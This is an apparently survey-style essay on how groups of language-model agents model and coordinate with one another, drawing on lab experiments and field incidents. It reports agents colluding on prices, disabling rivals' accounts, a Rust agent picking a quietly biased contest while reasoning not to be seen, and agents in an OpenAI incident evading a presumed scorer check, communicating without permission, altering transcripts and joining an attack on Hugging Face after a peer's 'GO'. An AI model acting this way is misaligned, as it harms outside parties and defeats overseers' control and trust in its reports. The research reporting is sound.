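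The synergy results are less clear. Significant synergy between pairs appeared in 37% of plain groups and 44% of persona groups, but only 18% of groups with the instruction. When Riedl sorted guesses into three categories instead of two, the conditions that showed synergy varied with the baseline. In groups with the instruction, three agents together predicted the group's error no better than the best pair among them. Riedl concludes that these agents were aligning with the shared feedback rather than forming more complex ties.

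### Whether the groups did better

GPT-4.1 groups succeeded about equally often in all three conditions. Neither synergy nor redundancy alone predicted success, but groups with both did better. A test of whether the instruction improved performance by increasing synergy gave a borderline result (p = 0.053). Riedl also ran 100 groups per condition with each of four other models. The table shows the percentage that succeeded.

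| Model | Plain | Personas | Personas and instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11 | 14 | 5.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 53 | 59 | 61 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 60 | 75 | 71 |
| Qwen3 | 51 | 71 | 58 |

Personas clearly helped Gemini and Qwen3. Adding the instruction changed how groups behaved but produced no clear gain in success for any model, and Qwen3 did worse with it. The instruction also told agents to complement one another, so the change in behavior may have come from being told to differ rather than from thinking about other minds. A condition with the instruction but no personas would have shown what the instruction does alone.

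Qwen3 reasons at length before answering, and some of its agents also got stuck doing so. When the feedback contradicted their own search, they kept reasoning about what the others might be doing. They noted that the others' guesses might have changed, tried assigning numbers to them, and reread the instructions. Other agents ended the loop by assuming that everyone else's guesses stayed the same. Riedl had to tell Qwen3 agents to repeat their last guess if they kept re-evaluating it.

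### People who stay put

That advice may be good for the whole group. *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj, 2026) compared language models with people in the same kind of game. In half the games, players learned only whether the total was too high or too low. In the other half, they also learned how far it was from the target. This extra information helped people at every group size. Groups of two or three people needed 4.3 rounds on average with it and 9.3 without it. The models gained little from it and often did worse, although some beat people in the games without it.

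The models overcorrected. When a total was 100 too high, human groups typically lowered it by about 77, while groups of models lowered it by about 139. In games with numerical feedback, 19% of players in the largest human groups kept the same guess for the entire game, something no language-model agent ever did. This left fewer people to make the corrections. Human groups also improved from game to game more reliably than the models did.

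A player who keeps its guess needs only a very simple model of the others, that they will respond to the same feedback. The agents often discussed other players' strategies in their written reasoning, but they still adjusted their guesses as if they had to fix much of the error themselves. Maini and colleagues later used reinforcement learning to reward a Qwen model for keeping its guess, and the model then kept it more often.

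### When copies crowd together

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes similar trouble in groups of Claude models. When 30 agents started building a game at the same time, 18 of them gave their separate working versions of the code the same name, "mvp-game-loop". The researchers asked each agent in another group to create something impressive. Although the agents could talk to one another, more than half built either a ray tracer, which draws images by simulating light, or a compiler that can translate its own source code.

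The agents' similarity is enough to explain the matching names. A more accurate model of the others wouldn't necessarily have helped. If each agent predicts that its copies will choose "mvp-game-loop" and switches to its second choice, the copies will make the same prediction and switch too. To choose different names, the agents need something that differs between them, such as an assigned number or a random choice. This may be why personas helped in the guessing game, since Riedl found no sign that it mattered which personas a group had.

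In another experiment, agents had to submit jobs to a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They wrote programs that requested a place 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs. Anthropic attributes this to agents behaving alike, but incentives could also explain it. An agent that sends more requests than the others is more likely to get a place, so very different agents could have ended up in the same situation.

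### Price collusion

Anthropic also had groups of three to eight agents compete as sellers with identical costs, each trying to maximise its own profit. In the standard version of this game, customers buy from the cheapest seller, so sellers keep undercutting one another until prices fall close to cost.

When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude in the first round, when one wrote that a price war "just burns everyone's margin". By the third round they had agreed on minimum prices. The agent that warned against a price war had correctly predicted how its rivals would respond to a price cut, so its model of them made the collusion easier.

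The agents matched one another's prices to the penny without communicating directly, by reading a public board of listings. Anthropic calls this collusion too, but it requires much less understanding of others. An agent can copy the price it sees, and copies of one model may calculate the same price independently. Competing sellers with the same costs would also end up with matching prices, so it matters more whether prices stayed well above cost. Repeating the experiment with sellers built on different models would show how much of the matching was due to the sellers sharing a model.

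### Tools and peers

Anthropic reports that agents work well together when they can treat one another as tools, sending a clear request and getting back a clear result. They do worse with peers that work alongside them for a long time, have their own goals and aren't under anyone's command.

Searching for security flaws is a relatively easy task for a group of agents, because one agent's mistake doesn't spoil another's work. Anthropic gave 45 agents a shared forum and asked them to find flaws in 15 software projects. Claude Mythos Preview agents found 266 flaws while processing 27 million tokens. Independent agents, each assigned a part of the code, found 21 while processing 6.5 million. These totals overstate the group's advantage, because about half the flaws it found were in code that the independent agents weren't told to search. In the code that both searched, they found flaws at a similar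 rate per token. But only 12 flaws were found by both, and the agents in the group built tools and specialised without being told to.

Building one program together was harder. Groups of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to make a fantasy game. They submitted changes to shared code, and these could conflict. With 80 agents, the older models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 submitted 876 and 980 changes but completed few of them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview got most of their changes accepted, but mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents regularly worked on one another's files and still got most changes accepted. Assigning roles or appointing a chief executive made little difference, and all the games were bad.

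An agent that keeps to its own files has less need to predict what the others will do, so the high acceptance rates of Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview are weak evidence that these models understand their peers. Sonnet 5's results are better evidence, though an agent could also avoid conflicts by checking the latest version of a file before changing it.

### Lost roles and plans

*AgentWorld* (Shu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested teams whose members had to depend on one another. In an online role-playing game, 3 to 20 agents with different skills had to complete tasks such as mining ore, smelting it and forging weapons. They could coordinate only by chat. Teams using Gemini 3 Flash, the best of the four main models, completed 52% of the tasks, while a single agent with all the roles and items completed 29%.

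Shu and colleagues found 61 communication errors in Gemini's messages. In 23 of them, agents repeated known information or asked about things that had already happened. One agent asked a wizard whether it had the sticks after the wizard had already made them into a staff. In ten other errors, agents confused roles, for example by asking the wrong teammate for coal. The researchers think the outdated messages probably came from agents misunderstanding or mispredicting each other's states. They didn't test this, and an agent that overlooked part of the chat would make the same mistakes.

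Frequent communication was not enough for the agents to succeed. GPT-5 Mini sent four times as many messages as Gemini but completed only 36% of the tasks. Gemini's success rate rose only to 60% when one agent could see every message and coordinate the team, so poor communication accounts for only some of the failures.

Shu and colleagues also report that fewer than a third of Gemini's actions contributed to success. This figure overstates the teams' waste because it counts every action in a failed task as useless. In the tasks Gemini completed, 61% of its actions contributed.

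In another comparison, none of the agents could chat, but some teams received a shared plan written by people. Teams with the plan completed 17.6% of tasks and teams without it 22.9%. These figures are consistent with six and eight successes in about 35 tasks, so the plan may have made no difference, but it is surprising that it didn't help. Shu and colleagues suggest that when something went wrong, agents with a plan waited for steps that depended on their teammates, while agents without one acted on what they saw. Without communication, agents with a plan couldn't update its predictions of what everyone would do.

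Agents may fail to use even accurate information about their teammates. In *Sanzaru* (2026), a set of team puzzles, agents read explicit descriptions of what their teammates could perceive and still sent messages the recipients couldn't receive. Agents may also disagree about the situation without noticing. *Consistent Plan-Act for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) describes cases in which one agent plans and another carries out the steps correctly, but the two understand the current situation differently. Coordination improved when both stated their understanding and settled any differences, although agents can also agree on something false.

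### Facts that only one agent has

Anthropic tested whether groups could combine what their members knew. Four agents discussed two options, such as two job candidates, and then voted for one. The facts they all shared favoured the wrong option, but each agent also had private facts, which together favoured the right one. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17–36% for groups of other models. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time, so the models could use the information once they had it.

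To succeed, an agent has to realise that the others don't know what it knows, which is a basic use of theory of mind. The others then have to take that one agent's report seriously even though everyone else seems to agree. An agent that follows the majority will fail at the second step even if it has a perfect model of what each member knows. Human groups often fail in the same way.

Agents can also trust too much. In another test, an agent chose between options, such as routes, based on reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. The agent could identify the liar by comparing the reports, but nobody warned it that a scout might be unreliable. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5 stayed at about 85% accuracy, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%.

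Anthropic concludes that all its models understand in the abstract that sources have their own incentives and that agreement isn't proof, but don't reliably act on this without prompting. Riemer and colleagues found the same gap between literal and functional theory of mind in simple games.

### Three agents and one server

In Anthropic's most hostile experiment, three instances of the same model shared a server, and each was told to rewrite the same Python program in a different language. None knew at first that the others existed. The researchers ran the experiment 120 times per model, for four hours each time.

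All the models soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They disabled one another's accounts and wrote programs that repeatedly shut down their rivals' work. One Opus 4.6 agent planned to make its Rust program identify itself as TypeScript, so that the TypeScript agent's monitoring program would leave it alone. The plan relied on an accurate prediction of what the rival's program would check for.

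Most conflicts between Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.6 agents ended by force or never ended. Between Mythos 5 agents, 98% of conflicts ended in a truce, though sometimes only after one agent locked the others out and then restored their access. Many of the agents that made peace apologised, removed their malicious code and asked for a human to step in.

Anthropic suspects that the older models escalated because they failed to consider the others' goals. But the agents did model the others' intentions, and they mistook conflicting instructions for hostility, much as the man with the spear in Dix's example might misread the woman who picks up an axe. The agents were copies with nearly identical tasks, so an agent that assumed the others were like itself would have guessed that they were following instructions too. Truces became possible when agents recognised that the others were also following instructions.

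In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents agreed to settle the matter with a performance contest. In one, the Rust agent looked for a test that would seem neutral to the others but probably favour Rust, and its private reasoning included a warning not to be seen doing so. Rust won, and the other two agents accepted the result and gave up the tasks their users had assigned.

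## Observation of agents outside designed experiments

Researchers designed the situations in all the experiments described so far. Field observation follows agents that are already busy with something else. It can cover more agents for longer, and it can reveal behaviour that nobody asked for or thought to test. AI Digest's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* calls the events in one such project "existence proofs". A single case shows that agents can do something, but not how often or why, because there is no comparison group that differs in only one respect. It can also be hard to tell how much of the behaviour came from the people who set the agents up.

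### Agents that found one another

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing several models on computer-security tasks, using tens of thousands of agents that were meant to work alone. About 1,200 of them communicated without permission, exchanging over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from the safety organisation Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and written reasoning. They published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

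About 95% of the agents were instances of one unreleased research model, and the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve in the intended way, so they looked for another way to pass. They soon had the correct answers, but they believed that an automatic scorer would also check how they had got them. They put days of work into getting around this check, which OpenAI's scorer did not make.

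Nobody had told these agents to cooperate, and OpenAI had tried to keep them apart. But it had chosen the tasks and had trained its models to work together in other settings.

Agents were often excited to discover the others. One wrote in its reasoning, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board". Within three hours of the first message on the main board, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. The agent that started the board thought the others had all discovered messaging independently, and didn't fully realise it had given them the idea.

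Agents chose names so that others could reply to them, and most kept the same name throughout. Their messages were extremely terse, yet readers often understood ones that seemed to lack essential context. Wijk and colleagues suggest this was because the writer and the reader were the same or similar models working on similar tasks. A reader can usually interpret a message from a copy of itself correctly by working out what it would have meant by the same words.

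### Duplicates, assignments and vetoes

About ten hours after the board's first message, a new agent announced that it had the same task as the board's founder and a much larger budget left. It asked for the founder's notes and promised to give credit. The founder called it a "new exact duplicate", decided that the newcomer could take over the research, and sent it a file of findings. The newcomer thought of the founder as its predecessor and decided to thank it.

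"Exact duplicate" meant an agent with the same task, but because nearly all the agents ran on one model, it was usually a copy as well. These two acted like separate agents. The newcomer picked a name to distinguish itself from the founder and offered credit and thanks as a colleague would. In Perrault and Wilder's experiment, by contrast, Sol treated itself and its continuation as if they shared one account.

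The newcomer became the board's main organiser and sent roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Of 30 randomly chosen agents, nine had received work that could be traced to it. Assignments helped the agents avoid the crowding seen in Anthropic's groups of copies, though the agents still sometimes duplicated or overwrote one another's work.

The agents also developed customs. Two of them independently invented a personal mailbox. Nobody wrote to the first mailbox, but the second received messages. Another agent copied the idea, and it spread much as names spread in the laboratory naming game.

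An agent could post "HOLD" to ask others to wait, or "VETO" to block a plan. In one team, a file disappeared while agent B, which was responsible for it, was silent. Agent D had a copy but wondered whether replacing the file without B's permission would be worse than leaving it missing. D looked at how the team had handled an earlier case, announced a countdown, and replaced the file when nobody objected. B later returned and thanked D. Another agent allowed only about 40 seconds for a veto on a riskier plan and went ahead when none came.

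An order from a peer could also override an agent's own judgement. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an agent that reasoned it should not run unauthorised code on an outside company's systems. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first agent took this as authorisation and continued, although the two had equal authority. Peers could hold an agent back, too. When one agent proposed emailing a stranger to ask for access to data, another vetoed this as manipulative, and the first dropped it.

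On July 13 an agent admitted that it had confused two names and posted as someone else, which set off an action nobody wanted. Another agent worried that peers might impersonate one another deliberately. Some agents then began digitally signing important messages, and by the end of the day 19 agents had signed 429. A signature could show that the same agent had written two messages, but not that others should follow that agent's instructions. At least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

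### Giving up one's own chances

Some of the group's experiments could make the agent running them fail its own task. The first agents to volunteer did so without being asked. One noted that it would never see the result itself, but that running the experiment would be altruistic.

Later, the organiser appointed recruiters to find agents with little budget left. One agent promised to take part, then tried to delay by two hours. A recruiter replied that the agent had nothing to lose and the result would help hundreds of others, adding "please honor commit". The agent wrote that its gut was against throwing away its remaining budget, "yet continuity and fairness says go". It seems to have gone through with the experiment, though Wijk and colleagues couldn't confirm this. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), Cotra lists this "peer altruism" among her surprises and describes the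 pressure as very human.

The sacrifices were often smaller than they sound. Many of the agents believed they had already disqualified themselves, and one reasoned that its prospects were "maybe already near zero". Every run was going to end anyway, so an agent gave up only a score and some remaining time. The agent that first proposed one of these experiments prepared to run it, decided the risk to its own task outweighed the small benefit to the group, and withdrew minutes before submitting its answer.

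### What the agents said they wanted

Wijk and colleagues had an AI system read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack during the busiest hour and tag every motive each agent expressed.

| Motive for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scoring, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Access that the group could share | 66 |
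| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the software they had to work on | 25 |
| Helping peers, strengthening the group, or reciprocity | 21 |

Only 21 mentioned helping peers, while 97 wanted information about the scoring. These figures concern the decision to join the attack, so they don't show why agents made sacrifices in other projects. The motives are also hard to separate, because information about the scoring would have helped both the agent that found it and everyone it told.

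### Why they helped one another

Shared goals explain much of the cooperation. Most of the agents had the same problem, and an agent lost little by sharing what it knew. But an agent that cared only about its own score should have left the risky experiments to others, like the free rider in the public goods game. Wijk and colleagues didn't notice any such free-riding, and they found very few explicit trades. Shared goals therefore explain the exchange of information better than the sacrifices.

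Concern for peers would explain the sacrifices, and some agents described their actions that way. Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026), in *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, consider it unclear whether this was the cause. The agents may instead have thought of the whole group as a larger self, in which case they weren't sacrificing anything for others.

Their own experiments show that help and expressions of concern don't always go together. They put five models in seven situations where one agent could treat another well or badly. In one, an agent could give up its place in a queue for computing time so that a newcomer could finish its work. Grok 4.3 did this most often and GPT-5.5 came second, yet Grok never comforted a struggling peer and GPT-5.5 rarely did. Claude Opus 4.8 comforted others more readily than it gave up its place. Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro treated models from their own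 family better than other models, while Grok treated its own family worse.

The online essay *Liquid intelligence* raises another objection to the explanation that the agents acted out of concern for others. If they had learned that concern from human values, they should also have cared about the people running the company. The essay points instead to the argument for cooperating with copies. That argument could justify agreeing in advance to a policy of sacrifice, if one agent's loss helped hundreds and any of them might be chosen. It is less convincing for an agent that already knows it will be the one to lose. Sol, which made up a small minority of these agents, also didn't cooperate on that basis in Perrault and Wilder's experiment.

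OpenAI believes the unauthorised communication began when agents generalised from training in which they were supposed to work together. It found that serious cases became more common over a training run that contributed to the research model. *OpenAI-HuggingFace* (Slocum, Palan and colleagues, 2026) reproduced parts of the incident with public models and found that agents contacted others far more often when told they had been trained to collaborate.

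The online essay *Reward sacrifice in the Hugging Face incident may generalize* proposes that group rewards could train agents to give up on their own tasks to help others. Suppose five agents train together and each receives a reward equal to the number of correct answers in the group. An agent with a 10% chance of solving its own task gives up on it to help the other four, which raises each one's chance by 5 percentage points. Its expected reward falls by 0.1 from its own task but rises by 0.2 from the others', so training would favour the sacrifice. The agent might then keep the habit in a test where rewards aren't shared. The essay infers group rewards from OpenAI's description of its multi-agent training and from the company's earlier game-playing systems, but OpenAI's account doesn't say how it rewarded these agents.

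A comment on the essay suggests that training may have taught agents to follow instructions they find in their surroundings. If so, an agent's sacrifices should depend on how strongly others ask for them. If group rewards were the cause, sacrifices should depend on how much the agent thinks the group will gain. The evidence is mixed, because the first volunteers acted on their own initiative but many later ones responded to recruiters.

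Imitation probably played a part too. Of 533 agents active on the board before the attack, more than 90% soon joined in. One acknowledged that the attack was outside its task but continued because its "peers" were "doing it". This resembles the conformity that De Marzo and colleagues found in the laboratory. But OpenAI also quotes agents that saw what the others were doing and refused to take part.

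Training to collaborate is the best supported of these explanations, because the evidence for it goes beyond what the agents wrote during the incident. But it doesn't rule out concern for peers, which training may have produced. Researchers could test this by running the same model with strangers instead of copies, or by checking whether it makes sacrifices that nobody requests. Such tests are unlikely soon, because OpenAI deactivated the research model after the incident and restricted access to it, even for its own researchers.

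### An investigation done largely by AI

Wijk and colleagues had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol agents to read about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. This took about $400,000 worth of computing, which OpenAI provided for free. They checked only some of the results by hand and didn't check the motives in the table above in detail.

Sol was an awkward choice of investigator because it was one of the models involved. It often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, so its summaries may make the agents seem kinder or better organised than they were. It also made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time. The researchers found no sign that it lied to them, but they aren't confident they would have noticed.

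Missing records are a smaller problem. The researchers could trace 99 of 100 randomly chosen messages to an agent in their collection. However, most transcripts lacked some activity, and agents had altered small parts of at least 7% of them.

The researchers could read the agents' full reasoning, not just summaries. Reasoning written during the events is better evidence than an explanation given afterwards. It can still mislead, because a model trained on many stories about loyal teams may write about fairness and sacrifice regardless of what led to its choice. Changing the circumstances would show which reasons mattered, but an observer can't do that after the event.

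### The AI Village

The AI Village began in 2025 with four agents running for two hours a day. By mid-2026 it had 27, running for eight hours a day (Kozobarich 2026, *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*). The agents run on models from several companies. Each has its own computer, and they communicate by group chat, email and shared documents. Kozobarich, who followed the project as an outside observer, describes it as closer to a field site than to a controlled experiment.

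People direct the agents much more here than in the July incident. AI Digest, which runs the Village, assigned 16 goals between April and December 2025. Goals last one to three weeks and have included opening online shops, reducing global poverty and giving one another therapy. Every few weeks the agents choose their own goals. At the start of each session, each agent receives a prompt describing its identity, the Village and its current work.

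The prompt also includes the agent's memory file. After every 40 actions, the agent decides what to add to this file, and it shortens the file when it gets too long. Much of what an agent knows about its past therefore comes from summaries it wrote. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.5 wrote, "I inherit myself in summary form."

Summaries can make an agent too sure of itself. An agent may record that it checked a document thoroughly and leave out the parts it was unsure about. During the same session, it can still compare this claim with a log of its actions. After the summary has been shortened several times, only the conclusion remains, and the agent accepts it as fact. If something is missing, the agent may invent an explanation. Other agents can then repeat the error and base their decisions on it.

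The agents know about this problem and leave notes, essays and even poems for their future selves, but they rarely go back to them. They write guides for newcomers without telling newcomers where to find them, and they relearn lessons they have already written down. In the July incident, the founder's successor used the founder's notes right away. It had asked for them, had the same task, and could still question the agent that wrote them. These differences may explain why the handover worked, though the models also differed.

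Kozobarich's account shows how a faulty self-model can arise and spread, but not how often this happens. Because the memory files are plain text, researchers could measure their influence directly. They could change "I checked this" to "I haven't checked this" in some copies of a file and see whether the agents using those copies did the check.

### Moltbook

Moltbook, a discussion site modelled on Reddit, opened in January 2026 for AI agents to post, comment and vote. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) reports that it had over 1.5 million registered agents within weeks, and *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) reports over two million. But agents can comment in large numbers without taking account of one another.

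*The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) tested whether agents interact with one another by looking for pairs that reply to each other repeatedly and for conversations that continue beyond a single reply. It found that in the early period many agents reacted separately to the same popular posts, while many other posts got little or no response. *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (2026) found that the top 10% of agents received nearly half of all interactions.

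*MoltNet* (2026), which followed 148,000 agents for a month, provides better evidence that agents adapt. After one of their posts got many upvotes, agents posted more, and their new posts matched the personality in their profile less closely. They adopted each community's customs and objected when others broke them. Hostile early comments led to more conflict in later replies, but agents usually left an argument instead of escalating it.

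These results suggest that agents respond to an audience, but they could do so without modeling any particular agent in it. An agent can learn which posts are popular, or copy the tone of the comments above its own, without considering what anyone believes. Owners could also have caused part of the upvote effect by telling their agents to post more after a success.

The main uncertainty is how much people steered the agents. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* describes a site with no human users in the loop, but *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* mentions continuing debates about whether the agents are genuine and whether people take part. *Form Without Function* (2026) cites a security report that calls Moltbook a social network "any human can control". Owners also set up their agents. A post that sounds spontaneous may therefore be an agent's own, a response to its owner's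 instructions, or written by a person.

Even groups of agents that researchers fully control are easy to misread. *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (2026) cites an audit that found most collective effects reported in societies of language models disappeared or reversed once researchers added proper controls. Researchers studying Moltbook can compare its network with human networks or with randomly rearranged versions of itself, but they can't rerun the site without upvotes to see what the agents would have done.

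### Project Deal

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude agents bought and sold real belongings for 69 of the company's employees. Claude first interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell or buy, at what price, and how they wanted their agent to behave. The agents then negotiated for a week without human intervention. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees then exchanged the goods.

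People therefore set the goals and often the style, but not the individual actions. One employee asked for an agent that talked like a down-on-his-luck cowboy, and the agent did. Another agent's owner told it to buy itself something, and it bought 19 ping-pong balls as a gift for itself. Because the owner had asked for the purchase, it was not clearly a sign of a self with its own wishes.

Project Deal also had some of the controls that field studies usually lack. Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel, and only the deals from one version counted. In two versions, each person's agent had an even chance of running on Claude Opus 4.5 or the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus agents got $2.68 more on average when selling and paid $2.45 less when buying, which are large differences given the median price of $12. Instructions to bargain aggressively made no significant difference.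 People with the weaker model didn't seem to notice their disadvantage, and they rated their deals as equally fair.

The experiment doesn't show whether Opus was better at judging what the other side would pay. For one lab-grown ruby, Opus asked for $60 and several buyers bid the price up to $65, while Haiku asked for $40 and settled for $35. Opus's higher opening price could explain much of the difference, even if Opus had no insight into the buyers. Researchers could test the two explanations separately by fixing the opening price, or by asking each agent to predict the highest offer its counterpart would accept.

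Some agents had an accurate but incomplete idea of the person they represented. One judged its owner's taste correctly but did not know what he owned, and bought him a snowboard identical to the one he already had. Agents could also be wrong about themselves. While arranging for one employee to spend a day with another's dog, an agent apologised for its late reply and said it had been busy moving into a new home. Anthropic suspects that the model was playing the part of a person chatting online and had lost track of being an AI agent. The two agents still reached an agreement, and the employees and the dog met as arranged.
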